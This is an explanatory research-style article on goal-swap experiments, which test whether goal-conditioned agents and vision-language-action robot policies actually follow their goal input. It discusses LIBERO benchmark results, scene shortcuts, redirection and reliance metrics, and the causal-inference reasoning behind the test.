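# Goal swapping as a test of whether an agent follows its goal input

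## Goal-conditioned policies and the swap test

A goal-conditioned policy is a trained agent that chooses its actions based on two inputs, an observation and a goal. It is usually written π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a given observation s and goal g. An operator can give the same network different tasks by changing g, without further training. A goal swap tests whether the agent follows g. The tester returns the agent to the same starting situation, replaces the goal with another that the agent could pursue there, and records which goal, if any, it achieves.

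The goal input, the part of the input that specifies g, can take several forms. It can be a set of coordinates, such as target positions for blocks, or a picture of the finished state; *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (2020) gives both as examples of goals that need no language. Pictures contain much that is irrelevant to the task, so some systems first learn a compact goal space and represent the goal as a short vector, as in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020). The goal can also be a sentence or a one-hot code, a vector of zeros with a single one whose position identifies the task. *ACTRCE* (2019) compared these two forms and found that only sentences let an agent act on goals absent from training, since a new code has nothing in common with the old ones. Some policies accept more than one form. For example, the robot model Octo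 takes either an instruction or a goal image, as the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes.

The scene is everything the agent faces apart from the goal input, including the layout, objects and starting state. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) separates the scene from the goal cleanly. Its agents play games in XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D environment, and receive a first-person view together with a goal built from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or holding it while an opponent is in sight. The simulator specifies the world and the goal separately, so the same world can be used for many games.

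XLand's agents learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to collect more of a reward that depends on the goal. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) sets out the standard objective, which is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, g). Here R is the reward for an action under goal g, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. In XLand the reward is 1 at every moment when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent almost never achieves its goal, so all-or-nothing rewards are scarce early in training, and many systems address this by relabelling goals. If the agent should push a block into the left corner but pushes it to the middle of the table, the training program stores the run a second time with "middle" as the goal, which makes it a successful example of reaching the middle. Relabelling also attaches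 many goals to runs that start in the same scene, so the agent learns from data in which g makes a difference.

Most robot policies that take language instructions learn by imitation. People steer the robot through each task by remote control, and the network learns to predict their movements. Training maximises the average of log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) over the recorded demonstrations, where aₜ is the demonstrated movement, oₜ the observation and ℓ the instruction. This average depends only on how well the network predicts the demonstrated movements, regardless of whether it uses the instruction or the camera image to do so.

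### What a high score leaves open

A policy takes a scene shortcut when it performs the task habitually paired with a scene, whatever goal the operator states. For example, if every demonstration recorded in a kitchen shows the bowl being moved to the plate, a policy trained on them can learn to do that task whenever it sees the kitchen and ignore the instruction. When asked to move the bowl to the plate, it succeeds every time, so it scores the same as a policy that follows the instruction. The two policies differ only on other requests, which the evaluation doesn't include.

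An ordinary evaluation exposes the shortcut only when several goals are possible in the same scene. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) describe such a case with a real two-armed robot in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. The instruction specified which of three ingredients to scoop into a bowl or, in another task, which of three vegetables to put into a pot. They observed that policies could rely on accidental regularities in the camera images. When they removed a component that feeds the instruction into the image processing, the robot went for the right item 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. If each item had appeared alone on the table, the test would not have revealed this failure.

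### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

Most recent swap experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. Developers start with a network trained on web data to relate images to text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. In the notation above, s is the camera images, often with readings from the robot's joints, and g is the instruction. Many VLAs predict a chunk of several movements at once and process new camera images only after executing them. Five models recur in the experiments.

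- OpenVLA is an open-source model with seven billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 970,000 robot episodes and, as *OpenVLA* (2024) describes, made it output movements as tokens, the way a language model outputs words.
- OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with the fine-tuning recipe of Kim and colleagues. It outputs chunks of movements as continuous numbers, and its average success on the LIBERO benchmark is 97.1%, against 76.5% for OpenVLA.
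- π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence (the π is part of the product's name). Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to a smaller "action expert" that generates smooth movements out of random noise.
- π0.5 is its successor. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained it on a wider mixture of robot and web data so that it could work in homes absent from training.
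- GR00T N1.7 is an open model for humanoid robots that NVIDIA (2026) released in April. The GR00T design, which *GR00T N1* (2025) introduced, pairs a vision-language model with a separate module for movements; NVIDIA puts the size of the N1.7 base model at three billion parameters.

The experiments mostly run these models in LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with a set of household tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) published for research on lifelong learning. Each task comes with a one-sentence instruction, 50 human demonstrations and a goal predicate, which is a test of the simulator's state that becomes true once the task is complete. The experiments use checkpoints (saved versions) of the models above that have been fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations.

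Most of the evidence comes from four suites of ten tasks each, which differ greatly in how much the scene alone reveals about the task. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) extracted the suites' structure from the task files. The last column below adds what the scene reveals in practice.

| Suite | Scenes | What the ten tasks require | What is left for the sentence to supply |
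|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | Ten different goals, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove | The whole goal |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 set of objects, in varying layouts | Put a bowl on the plate | Which of two identical bowls |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Put one item in the basket | On paper, which item; in practice often nothing |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | Ten multi-step goals | Little |

The Object suite tests language less than it appears to. Every instruction names a different item, but each scene goes with a single task, so a policy can identify the target by recognising the scene. It hardly needs to look for the target either. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, measured the standard starting states and found that the target stays in the same place across all 50 in six of the ten tasks and shifts by at most 1.9 centimetres in the other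 four. The Long suite has tasks with several conditions that must all hold at once, such as turning on the stove and putting the moka pot on it (*WorldFailBench*, 2026). Its ten tasks use nine scenes, so the objects on the table usually determine what the robot should do.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured how much this matters by giving each policy the instruction for a different task from the same suite while still scoring it on the scene's original task. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the scene's usual item 96% of the time even though the instruction named the wrong one. In Spatial, it picked the usual bowl 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a blind choice between two bowls. In Goal, its success fell to zero, as did that of OpenVLA and π0.5. So one model, with a reported average of 97.1%, depends completely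 on its instruction in one suite and hardly at all in another. The older OpenVLA lost at least 97% of its success under a wrong instruction in every suite, which shows that a policy doesn't have to rely on the scene even when the scene is enough to identify the task.

These experiments test language only in a limited sense. Li and colleagues point out that developers fine-tune each released OpenVLA or OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint on ten fixed strings and then test it on the same ten. Liu and colleagues found in their original experiments that policies did no better with the encoded meaning of the task descriptions than with encoded task numbers. Swapping two training sentences in LIBERO is therefore close to swapping two codes, so findings about how policies use the goal input should carry over better to agents with coded goals than to robots that must handle free-form speech.

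### The swap, step by step

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, describe the simplest form of the procedure, on LIBERO-Goal. They load one of the benchmark's stored starting states and let the objects settle. The task that the state belongs to is the original goal. They run the policy once with that task's instruction, then restore the same state and run it again with the instruction for another task from the same kitchen, the named goal. Both runs use the same random seeds, so the simulator puts the fixtures in the same places and the policy draws the same noise when it generates movements. After every step, up to a limit of 300, a program evaluates the goal predicates of all ten tasks. Jang and colleagues use 200 starting states, 20 from each task, and compare the runs from each state.

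Only the sentence differs within such a pair, so a difference in behaviour should come from the sentence. But identical runs can also differ slightly. Li and colleagues ran one configuration of OpenVLA-OFT, which involves no random sampling, twice on the same 500 starting states, and 4% of the outcomes changed because the hardware rounds its arithmetic differently under load. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence of whether the policy responds to the sentence.

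A swap test should record whether the agent completed more than one goal. In their swaps on LIBERO-Goal, Ide and colleagues record completion of both the original and the named task. Li and colleagues score only the original task, so when the arm doesn't complete it, their score can't show whether the arm achieved the named goal, completed some third task, or knocked over the wine bottle. Jang and colleagues record the most detail, sorting the runs that complete nothing by whether the gripper touched an object, the arm moved at least five centimetres without contact, or the robot stayed where it was. They also confirmed that none of the ten predicates was already true at the start. The same check matters in XLand, where a player who begins next to the purple sphere can satisfy "be near the purple sphere" by standing still.

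When Jang and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction, it completed the original task in 9.0% of runs, down from 96.0%, but it completed some task in 94.0%, most often putting the bowl on the plate. These checkpoints were not trained on blank instructions, so the default behaviour a blank triggers may not show how they respond to a normal sentence. For this reason, Li and colleagues prefer to use another task's instruction, which is fluent and familiar, with only its content wrong for the scene's usual task.

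The test can still mislead if the new goal never reaches the policy or if stray text is added to it. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports the first problem in LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the benchmark. Each task file contained the new instruction, but the evaluation code took the policy's instruction from the file name. The policy received the old instruction and was scored on the new task, so even a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. LIBERO-Plus, another variant, has the second problem. It appends camera settings and similar parameters to most of its instructions, and when Ide and colleagues removed them, the success rate of one small VLA rose by as much as 51.7 percentage points.

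The named goal must also be achievable. After correcting the delivery fault, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* ran a scripted controller that took the target from the delivered sentence and the object positions from the simulator. The controller succeeded in 90 of 100 runs on altered Object tasks where π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%. The tasks were therefore possible for the arm, but a scripted controller can't show whether π0.5 could do them with the skills it had learned.

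This procedure does not depend on language. It needs a scene the tester can restore, a second goal the agent could achieve in it, and a way to check whether each goal was achieved. XLand offers all three. When the goal is a set of coordinates, the tester has to decide how close counts as success. A goal image has to show a state the agent can reach from the present scene, so a photograph of another kitchen would not be valid. On physical robots, people put the objects back by hand, so the two starting states match only approximately.

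### Why the answer matters

People direct a goal-conditioned agent through its goal input. If the agent ignores that input, an operator cannot make it stop one task and start another by editing the goal, however well the agent scores on benchmarks. This problem is similar to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent outside its training conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

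Changing the goal while the robot is moving directly tests this control. In the procedure *DeRail* (2026) describes for LIBERO-Goal, the policy starts on one instruction, the tester replaces it after a set number of steps, and the program discards any movements still queued from the old instruction. Otherwise, the robot would keep following the old instruction for a while. Ide and colleagues report that π0.5 by default executes fifty movements between observations, which takes two and a half seconds at LIBERO's control rate.

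In *Heed* (2026), researchers changed the instruction mid-run for a GR00T N1.7 checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal. When the change came at 10% of the median run length, the robot completed only the new task in 123 of 360 runs and only the old one in 57. At 25%, the counts were 15 and 143, and at 85% they were 0 and 322. The same checkpoint can use the instruction when it is in place from the first step, succeeding in 81 of 100 runs in one series and 82 of 100 in another. Either the instruction loses its influence once a movement is under way, or the policy cannot carry out the new task from a half-finished position that its demonstrations hardly cover.

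The results for π0.5 in the same work suggest that the first explanation is incomplete. After the instruction changed, π0.5 completed the new task in only 18 of 2,160 runs, but it completed neither task in 1,511. If the new instruction had no effect, the policy should have finished the old task in most of those runs.

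## What a goal swap can measure

A swap test is an experiment that changes only the goal input, g, and keeps the scene, s, the same. In an ordinary benchmark, the scene and the goal both change from one task to the next, so a difference in behaviour between two tasks could come from either. In causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, do(g) means that an experimenter sets g instead of observing it. The tester compares the agent's behaviour under do(g₁) and do(g₂), with s fixed.

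A tester can measure the effect of a goal swap on the next action or on the final outcome. For the next action, the effect is the distance between the distributions π(a | s, g₁) and π(a | s, g₂). A common choice is total variation distance, which is 0 when the policy acts identically under both goals and 1 when no action is possible under both. For the outcome, the effect is the change in the probability of achieving a goal. If G2 is the result that g₂ describes, this change is P(G2 | s, do(g₂)) − P(G2 | s, do(g₁)).

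These two effects can differ widely. When Li and colleagues reworded the instructions in LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT predicted measurably different movements, but its success rate changed by only one percentage point because it corrected its movements as new camera images came in. The reverse can also happen. Three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal involve putting the same bowl on the stove, the plate or the cabinet. A policy that follows all three instructions perfectly may start each task by reaching for the bowl in the same way, so comparing only the first movements would show no effect.

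### Matched starts and the noise floor

A simulator can restore the starting state and run the agent again with a different goal, so the tester can compare two runs from the same start. A clinical trial has to compare groups because a doctor can't give one patient two different drugs at the same moment and see both results. The tester looks at the starts where the two runs end differently, since the others give no information about the goal's effect. McNemar's test, which Jang and colleagues use, gives the probability that these starts would split at least this unevenly between the two goals if the goal made no difference.

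Using the same random seeds for both runs doesn't remove all the chance variation. Once the arm has moved differently in the two runs, the same random numbers are paired with different camera images. Jang and colleagues repeated their runs under an empty instruction with four sets of seeds and found that the overall rates were stable, but the outcome from a single starting state often changed. A swap test therefore measures a difference in rates over many starts.

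The tester needs a noise floor, the amount of variation between repeated runs under one goal, to judge whether a difference is large enough to count. Jang and colleagues measured it for the first chunk of movements. From each of 50 starting states, they queried the policy ten times with the correct instruction, changing only the random noise, and computed the distance between every pair of chunks from the same state. They took the 95th percentile of the resulting 2,250 distances per model as the threshold. For a GR00T N1.7 checkpoint that they had fine-tuned themselves, the threshold was 1.179 in standardised units. The median distance between its chunks for the task's instruction and for an empty one was 2.670, so the instruction clearly changed the first chunk.

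π0.5 gave a less clear result. For 22.0% of starts, its chunk for the correct instruction was no further from its chunk for an empty instruction than the threshold. These cases were concentrated in three tasks, and one of them was its default task, putting the bowl on the plate. In that task the instruction names what the policy would have done anyway, so a small difference is to be expected even from a policy that follows its instruction.

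Task completion rates are noisy too. Li and colleagues calculated that with 500 paired runs of OpenVLA-OFT they could at best detect a difference of 2.6 percentage points. Two evaluations of the older OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, with the same instructions and 100 runs each, gave completion rates of 50% and 55%. Differences of this size between an original and a swapped goal are not evidence that the swap had an effect.

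### Empty and garbled goals

Deleting the goal is easier than finding another valid one, and many evaluations delete it instead of swapping it. Deletion shows the agent's default behaviour. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from three LIBERO policies. Success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 10.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 10.2% for π0.5. A policy that did the same task every time would score about the same, because the suite tests ten tasks equally often. Jang and colleagues recorded the completed tasks and found that each policy's most frequent task stayed the same whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx".

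Garbled text instead tests how well the policy copes with unfamiliar input. The clearest case is SmolVLA, a small VLA that Ide and colleagues ran on LIBERO-Goal. When they gave it the instruction for another task, it completed that task in 82.8% of runs, so it does use the instruction. When they gave it the correct instruction with two irrelevant adverbs at the end, such as "instead presumably", its success rate fell from 77.6% to 16.0%. The success rates of six of the other seven models changed by less than five points. A tester who had tried only the garbled text could have concluded that SmolVLA makes little use of language.

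The same distinction applies to other goal inputs. Setting a target position to all zeros doesn't delete the goal, since the zero point may be a real place on the table. Setting a one-hot code to all zeros gives the agent an input it never saw in training. Swapping in another valid goal avoids both problems.

### What training leaves undecided

Suppose that every scene in the training data came with exactly one goal, h(s), as is nearly the case in LIBERO outside the Goal suite. Now take any policy π that fits the demonstrations and construct another from it:

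π̃(a | s, g) = π(a | s, h(s))

The new policy, π̃, ignores g and chooses its actions from the scene alone. In every recorded example g equals h(s), so π and π̃ have the same value for each term in the average that imitation learning maximises, and therefore the same average. More demonstrations of the same kind would only add terms on which the two agree. The same is true of learning from reward if training always pairs scene s with goal h(s), because both policies then take the same actions and receive the same reward.

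The policies behave differently only when someone states a different goal, g₂, in scene s. π may pursue G2, whereas π̃ still does the usual task. The data don't favour either policy, so which one is learned depends on the network, its earlier training and which pattern is easier to learn. For example, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT share a backbone and demonstrations but react very differently to a wrong instruction in LIBERO-Object. Li and colleagues caution that OpenVLA-OFT also receives wrist-camera images and joint readings, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

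Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and it affects unseen scenes as well as unseen goals. For example, the models π0.5 and X-VLA both succeed on about 98% of LIBERO-Object's standard starts when they make the same number of movements per observation. Ide and colleagues moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only positions where a third model usually succeeded. With the object moved, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of runs and X-VLA in 22.1%.

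In causal inference, estimating a treatment's effect from records requires overlap, also called positivity, which means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors gave one drug to everyone over sixty and another to everyone younger, the records can't separate the effect of the drug from that of age. For a goal-conditioned policy, overlap means that P(g | s) > 0 for every goal g that someone might state in scene s. When each scene has only one goal, the data lack overlap because that goal has probability 1 and all others have probability 0.

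Overlap fails here in the training data, but the tester can still run the missing combination (s, g₂) and measure π's behaviour there directly. There is no basis for expecting any particular result, though, and a policy that does the usual task there is still consistent with everything its training required.

Fang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem. The probability of an action given an observation o and an instruction l is proportional to P(a | o) · P(l | a, o). The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. If each scene has only one instruction, the second factor equals 1 for every demonstrated action and drops out. Fang and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which several tasks are feasible in a scene, fine-tuning covers a few of them, and the model may have seen the rest in earlier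 training on other robot data. Whether a scene-instruction pair counts as unseen therefore depends on how much of the model's training history the tester knows.

Overlap is also a matter of degree. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) measure it by the conditional mutual information I(A; G | S), which is how much knowing the goal helps predict the action when the state is already known. It is zero if the state determines the goal. Their agents have no language input. They move simulated cubes towards goal states, and training relabels each recorded run by using states the agent reached later in the run as goals. Relabelling pairs the same state with many goals, but knowing a distant goal can still add very little to a prediction of the next action. For example, an agent can usually arrange three objects in any of six orders,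 so the finished arrangement doesn't determine which object to pick up first.

To see whether this matters, Zhou and colleagues trained policies on increasingly distant goals and tested all of them on nearby ones, which a planner supplied one after another. As the training goals got more distant, policies trained by imitation became much worse at reaching the nearby goals, although the test stayed the same. Policies trained by reinforcement learning held up better. In both, actions depended less on the goal and more on the state. The data must therefore include several goals per scene to teach a policy to use g, but that isn't sufficient.

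The argument applies to every recorded frame of a run. In LIBERO-Goal, the opening view of the kitchen occurs with all ten goals, but a view of the gripper holding the wine bottle occurs with only two, because only two tasks involve the bottle. Overlap therefore shrinks as a demonstration proceeds. This may partly explain why, in *Heed*, the GR00T checkpoint rarely switched to a new instruction given late in a run.

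### Trained, recombined, new and infeasible goals

A goal swap can show different things depending on how the new pair of scene and goal relates to the training data. The table orders the possible cases by how far they are from that data.

| Swap to | In training | If the agent achieves the named goal | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained pair | Scene and goal occurred together | It uses g to choose among goals it learned in this scene | It probably disregards g, provided it normally succeeds at this pair |
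| A recombined pair | Both occurred, but never together | It follows g against the habit of the scene | It may disregard g or be unable to reach the goal from here |
| A new goal | The goal or its wording never occurred | It can also interpret goals beyond its training | It may also have failed to understand g |
| An infeasible goal | Nothing the agent can do achieves it | Does not arise | Only its other behaviour is informative |

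Trained pairs show most clearly whether an agent disregards its goal input, because the tester can check the agent's skill separately. If a policy opens the drawer in 95% of ordinary runs but never when the tester swaps that instruction in, lack of skill can't explain the failure. In LIBERO-Goal, the starting conditions of swapped and ordinary runs match closely but not exactly, because the stored starts for different tasks place the objects slightly differently. Success on trained pairs shows relatively little, since a policy could succeed with ten memorised movements and a rule for choosing among them.

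Recombined pairs are harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning researchers study them as stitching, which *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) describes as solving new combinations of familiar states and goals. In an example from *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024), some recorded runs pass through state 2 and others reach state 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. An agent could get there by joining parts of different runs, but the pair "in state 2, with goal 4" never occurs in training. Agents that learn by supervised prediction may be unable to join runs this way, so one of them could fail this swap even if it uses its goal input whenever it has learned a route.

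If a goal is new to the agent, the agent must also work out what g means. A robot that has never heard the word "ramekin" may fail to fetch one only because it doesn't know the word, and that failure doesn't show how it would treat a goal it understands.

An infeasible goal, such as "paint the cabinet red", cannot be achieved, so there is no success to record. The agent should usually stay still. If it carries on with the scene's usual task, the scene or some default is controlling it at that point. If it stops, it may have recognised the problem or been confused by the odd input. Testers can create infeasible goals by accident. Li and colleagues checked the task files and found that none of their swapped instructions for LIBERO-Long could be carried out in the scene, and that four of the ten for LIBERO-Object named an item that wasn't there. On the other six, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the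 usual item in 96.0% of runs, so the missing items don't explain its behaviour.

### Redirection rate and reliance share

Two numbers summarise most swap experiments. The redirection rate is the share of swapped runs in which the agent achieves the named goal. The reliance share, which Li and colleagues introduced for robot policies as the "language share", is the fraction of success on the original goal that disappears when the tester states another:

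reliance share = (correct − wrong) / correct

Here "correct" and "wrong" are both success rates on the original goal. The tester states that goal when measuring "correct" and a different goal when measuring "wrong". Neither rate measures how often the agent achieves the different goal.

In an invented example, three policies start in a scene whose original goal is G1. When given G1 as the goal, each policy reaches it in 95 of 100 runs. The tester then repeats the 100 runs for each policy with G2 as the named goal and records which goal the policy achieves first in each run.

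| Policy | Told G2: reaches G2 | Told G2: reaches G1 | Told G2: reaches neither | Redirection rate | Reliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 95% |
| B | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 10 | 5 | 85 | 10% | 95% |

Both numbers show that B takes the scene shortcut. A follows its goal. C has the same reliance share as A, since (95 − 5) / 95 is about 95% for both, but it seldom does what the tester asked. An operator could redirect A by editing the goal but could not redirect C, and only the record of the goals achieved distinguishes the two. C's behaviour clearly depends on g, but neither number shows whether C tries to reach G2 and lacks the skill or breaks down when the goal doesn't fit the scene.

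The redirection rate needs its own baseline, because an agent may achieve the named goal by chance or by default. Policy C reached G1 in 95 of 100 runs when told G1, so at most 5 could have ended in G2. An increase from 5 to 10 in 100 runs could be due to chance. Jang and colleagues make a similar comparison by giving the robot an empty instruction from the same starts and counting how often it completes the named task. Two GR00T checkpoints did so in 3.0% and 5.0% of runs. It also helps to know how often the agent achieves G2 when G2 is the original goal. If policy C did so in only 12 of 100 ordinary runs, a redirection rate of 10% would be close to the highest it could reach.

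The reliance share has a different weakness. It is meant to measure how much of the agent's success requires the goal input, but Li and colleagues point out that it gives only an upper bound, because a wrong goal can also lead the agent away from something it would otherwise have done. Suppose that policy A, without a goal, would recognise the scene and reach G1 in 60 of 100 runs. Then only 35 of its 95 successes (37%) need the goal input. Its reliance share is still 95%, because it heads for G2 when given G2, even in those 60 runs. A low share is therefore easier to interpret than a high one, because if success hardly falls under a wrong goal, the agent didn't need the right one.

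Removing the goal altogether doesn't give a clean estimate either. The results of Fang and colleagues imply that π0.5 loses 42% of its success on LIBERO-Object without an instruction, compared with a reliance share of 67% in the work of Li and colleagues. On LIBERO-Spatial, though, the missing instruction reduced success slightly more than the wrong one did, by 31% compared with 27%.

The share is also unstable when there are few runs or the agent often fails at the original goal, because the formula divides by the success rate on that goal. Li and colleagues computed the share for single tasks, some with only ten runs, and got values as low as −50%. Taken literally, this would mean that the wrong instruction improved the policy's performance by half.

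### Why a goal-blind baseline is not enough

Instead of swapping goals, a researcher can train a second policy that never receives g. If this goal-blind baseline matches the full policy, the scenes are enough to identify the tasks. If the baseline fails, that doesn't prove that the full policy uses its goal. Research on language understanding, where such partial-input baselines are common, shows why.

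The standard case is SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Many models do far better than chance from the hypothesis alone, which exposes accidental patterns in the data. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neither, and six further combinations complete the scheme so that no single word reveals the answer. A baseline that sees only one sentence can do no better than guess, even though a model that sees both can score perfectly by memorising the nine combinations, without understanding either sentence.

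The original dataset contains such patterns too. A model that saw only the hypothesis reached 70.10% accuracy, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. One such noun was "camera". Boys who face a camera in the training data are usually smiling, so "camera" together with "the boy is crying" tends to mean contradiction.

When a goal-blind baseline fails, two possibilities remain open for the goal-conditioned policy. The full policy may have found a cue in the scene that the baseline missed, perhaps because the baseline was a smaller network or had less training. In LIBERO-Goal, for instance, the slight differences between the stored starts could in principle reveal the task. Or the full policy may depend on g, but only as a code word that it uses with the scene to look up an entry in a memorised table. Swapping the full policy's goal can rule out the first possibility.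 If the robot carries out the named task from another task's start, it isn't identifying the task by its start.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a given model uses it. The older OpenVLA, for example, doesn't rely on the cue in LIBERO-Object's scenes. To find out what a particular model uses, a researcher has to change one part of its input and observe how that model responds. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses this approach for models that compare sentences, and the goal swap applies it to agents.

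The memorised table is harder to rule out. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes it as a policy π(a | k(g)), where k(g) is the training instruction most similar to g. If each instruction was always paired with nearly the same movement in the demonstrations, this policy fits them as well as one that looks for the named object. It would pass any swap between trained pairs, because each instruction retrieves a movement that works in that scene. To expose it, the tester has to keep the goal and change the scene, for example by exchanging the positions of the bowl and the wine bottle.

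## Swaps between goals trained in the same scene

LIBERO-Goal gives the clearest evidence that robot policies can follow their goal input. Its ten tasks share one kitchen and the demonstrations cover all ten, so every swap gives the policy a goal it was trained on in that scene. Three studies recorded whether the robot completed the task named by the new goal, and it did so about as often as it does from that task's own starting states.

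### Redirection rates

Jang and colleagues ran the swap on two checkpoints of GR00T N1.7. One is NVIDIA's LIBERO-Goal version. They trained the other from NVIDIA's LIBERO-Long checkpoint, using only 20 demonstrations of each Goal task. For each starting state, they chose the named task by rotating through the nine tasks that the state doesn't belong to. The 200 runs per checkpoint therefore cover all 90 ordered pairs of tasks, with two or three runs for each pair.

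| Share of 200 runs | NVIDIA's checkpoint | Retrained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Named task completed after the swap | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Same task completed with an empty instruction | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Original task completed after the swap | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Original task completed with its own instruction | 96.0% | 92.5% |

Across the paired starts, the effect was almost entirely in one direction. With NVIDIA's checkpoint, 183 starts led to the named task only with the instruction that named it, and one did so only with an empty instruction. For the retrained checkpoint, the split was 179 to 1.

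The failures don't suggest a scene shortcut either. The retrained checkpoint missed the named task in 16 runs, and in 14 of those it completed none of the ten tasks. NVIDIA's checkpoint failed in eight runs and completed none of the tasks in any of them. Both checkpoints fail about as often on ordinary instructions, so these are probably the robot arm's usual handling errors.

The two checkpoints share an architecture, so the result could be specific to GR00T. Ide and colleagues tested eight other models, with 500 runs each. In each run, the model began from one task's starting state and received the instruction for the next task on the list. This covers only ten pairs of tasks, but it uses every task's instruction equally often, so the redirection rate and the ordinary success rate are averages over the same ten tasks.

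| Model | Success with the original instruction | Named task completed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 81.2% | 75.8% |
| π0.5 | 87.4% | 86.4% |
| SmolVLA | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| SmolVLA-LP (SmolVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus) | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Evo-1 | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| VLA-JEPA | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 98.8% |

No model completed the original task in any of the 4,000 swapped runs. Redirection rates range from 75.8% to 98.8%, mostly because the models differ in how well they perform tasks in general. Each model's rate is within 5.4 percentage points of its ordinary success rate, and five of the eight did slightly better after the swap than before it. π0 has the lowest redirection rate, and it also fails almost a fifth of its ordinary runs.

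Settings unrelated to the goal also affect these rates. When Ide and colleagues had π0.5 execute ten movements instead of fifty between observations, its success with ordinary instructions rose from 87.4% to 95.2%. Its redirection rate of 86.4% therefore doesn't mean it ignores one instruction in seven.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT each completed the named task in 97% of swapped runs. Li and colleagues had shown that OpenVLA-OFT stops doing the original task when given a wrong instruction, but not that it does the named task instead. The result holds only where the scene doesn't determine the task. In LIBERO-Object, where it does, OpenVLA-OFT completed the named task in at most 1% of swapped runs.

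All of these rates are for instructions given before the arm moves. Jang and colleagues also gave the retrained checkpoint all ten instructions from the same observation and compared the chunks of movements it predicted. At the first step, 11.1% of instruction pairs produced chunks that differed by no more than the noise threshold. At step 75, when the gripper had usually touched something, 94.6% did. By then the instruction had little effect on the next movements. This fits the results of *Heed*, in which another GR00T checkpoint seldom switched to an instruction given late in a run.

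### Partial instructions and a competing cue

Xie and Alanwar also made the swapped instruction gradually less informative, which shows how much of the sentence the policies need.

| Form of the swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT completes the named task | π0.5 completes the named task |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| Some words dropped | 67% | 77% |
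| Gibberish or nothing | 10–13% | 7–12% |

The rate falls as the sentence loses content, so the policies respond to that content and not merely to the presence of text. The remaining 7–13% comes from runs in which the policy's default task happened to be the named one, not from instruction following.

In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar tried to create a scene shortcut. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on LIBERO-Goal with a small coloured square painted into a corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. A policy could therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly by using the colour and ignoring the instruction. They trained a second policy without the squares for comparison.

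The policy didn't learn the shortcut. When the square indicated the original task and the instruction named another, the policy completed the named task in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task the square indicated in only 7–8% of runs, compared with 3–6% for the policy trained without squares.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the base model had already learned to act on instructions, which was enough to fit the new demonstrations, so training put little pressure on it to learn the colours. If they are right, a policy takes a scene shortcut only if its training data allow one and the shortcut is easier to learn than following the goal input. A small square may be a poor stand-in for the cues in other suites, such as which objects are on the table and where, because a vision model already represents those.

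The order of learning could also matter for agents without language. A policy that has already learned to reach many target positions might keep using the coordinates when a designer fine-tunes it on scenes that reveal the target. A policy trained on those scenes from the beginning would lack that earlier training. The coloured squares don't test this case, because OpenVLA's earlier training used language and robot data.

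### Instructions that name no possible task

Jang and colleagues tested six LIBERO checkpoints with an empty instruction. All six moved in every one of their 200 runs, and five of them often completed a task. An operator might expect a robot that follows its instructions to stay still when it has none.

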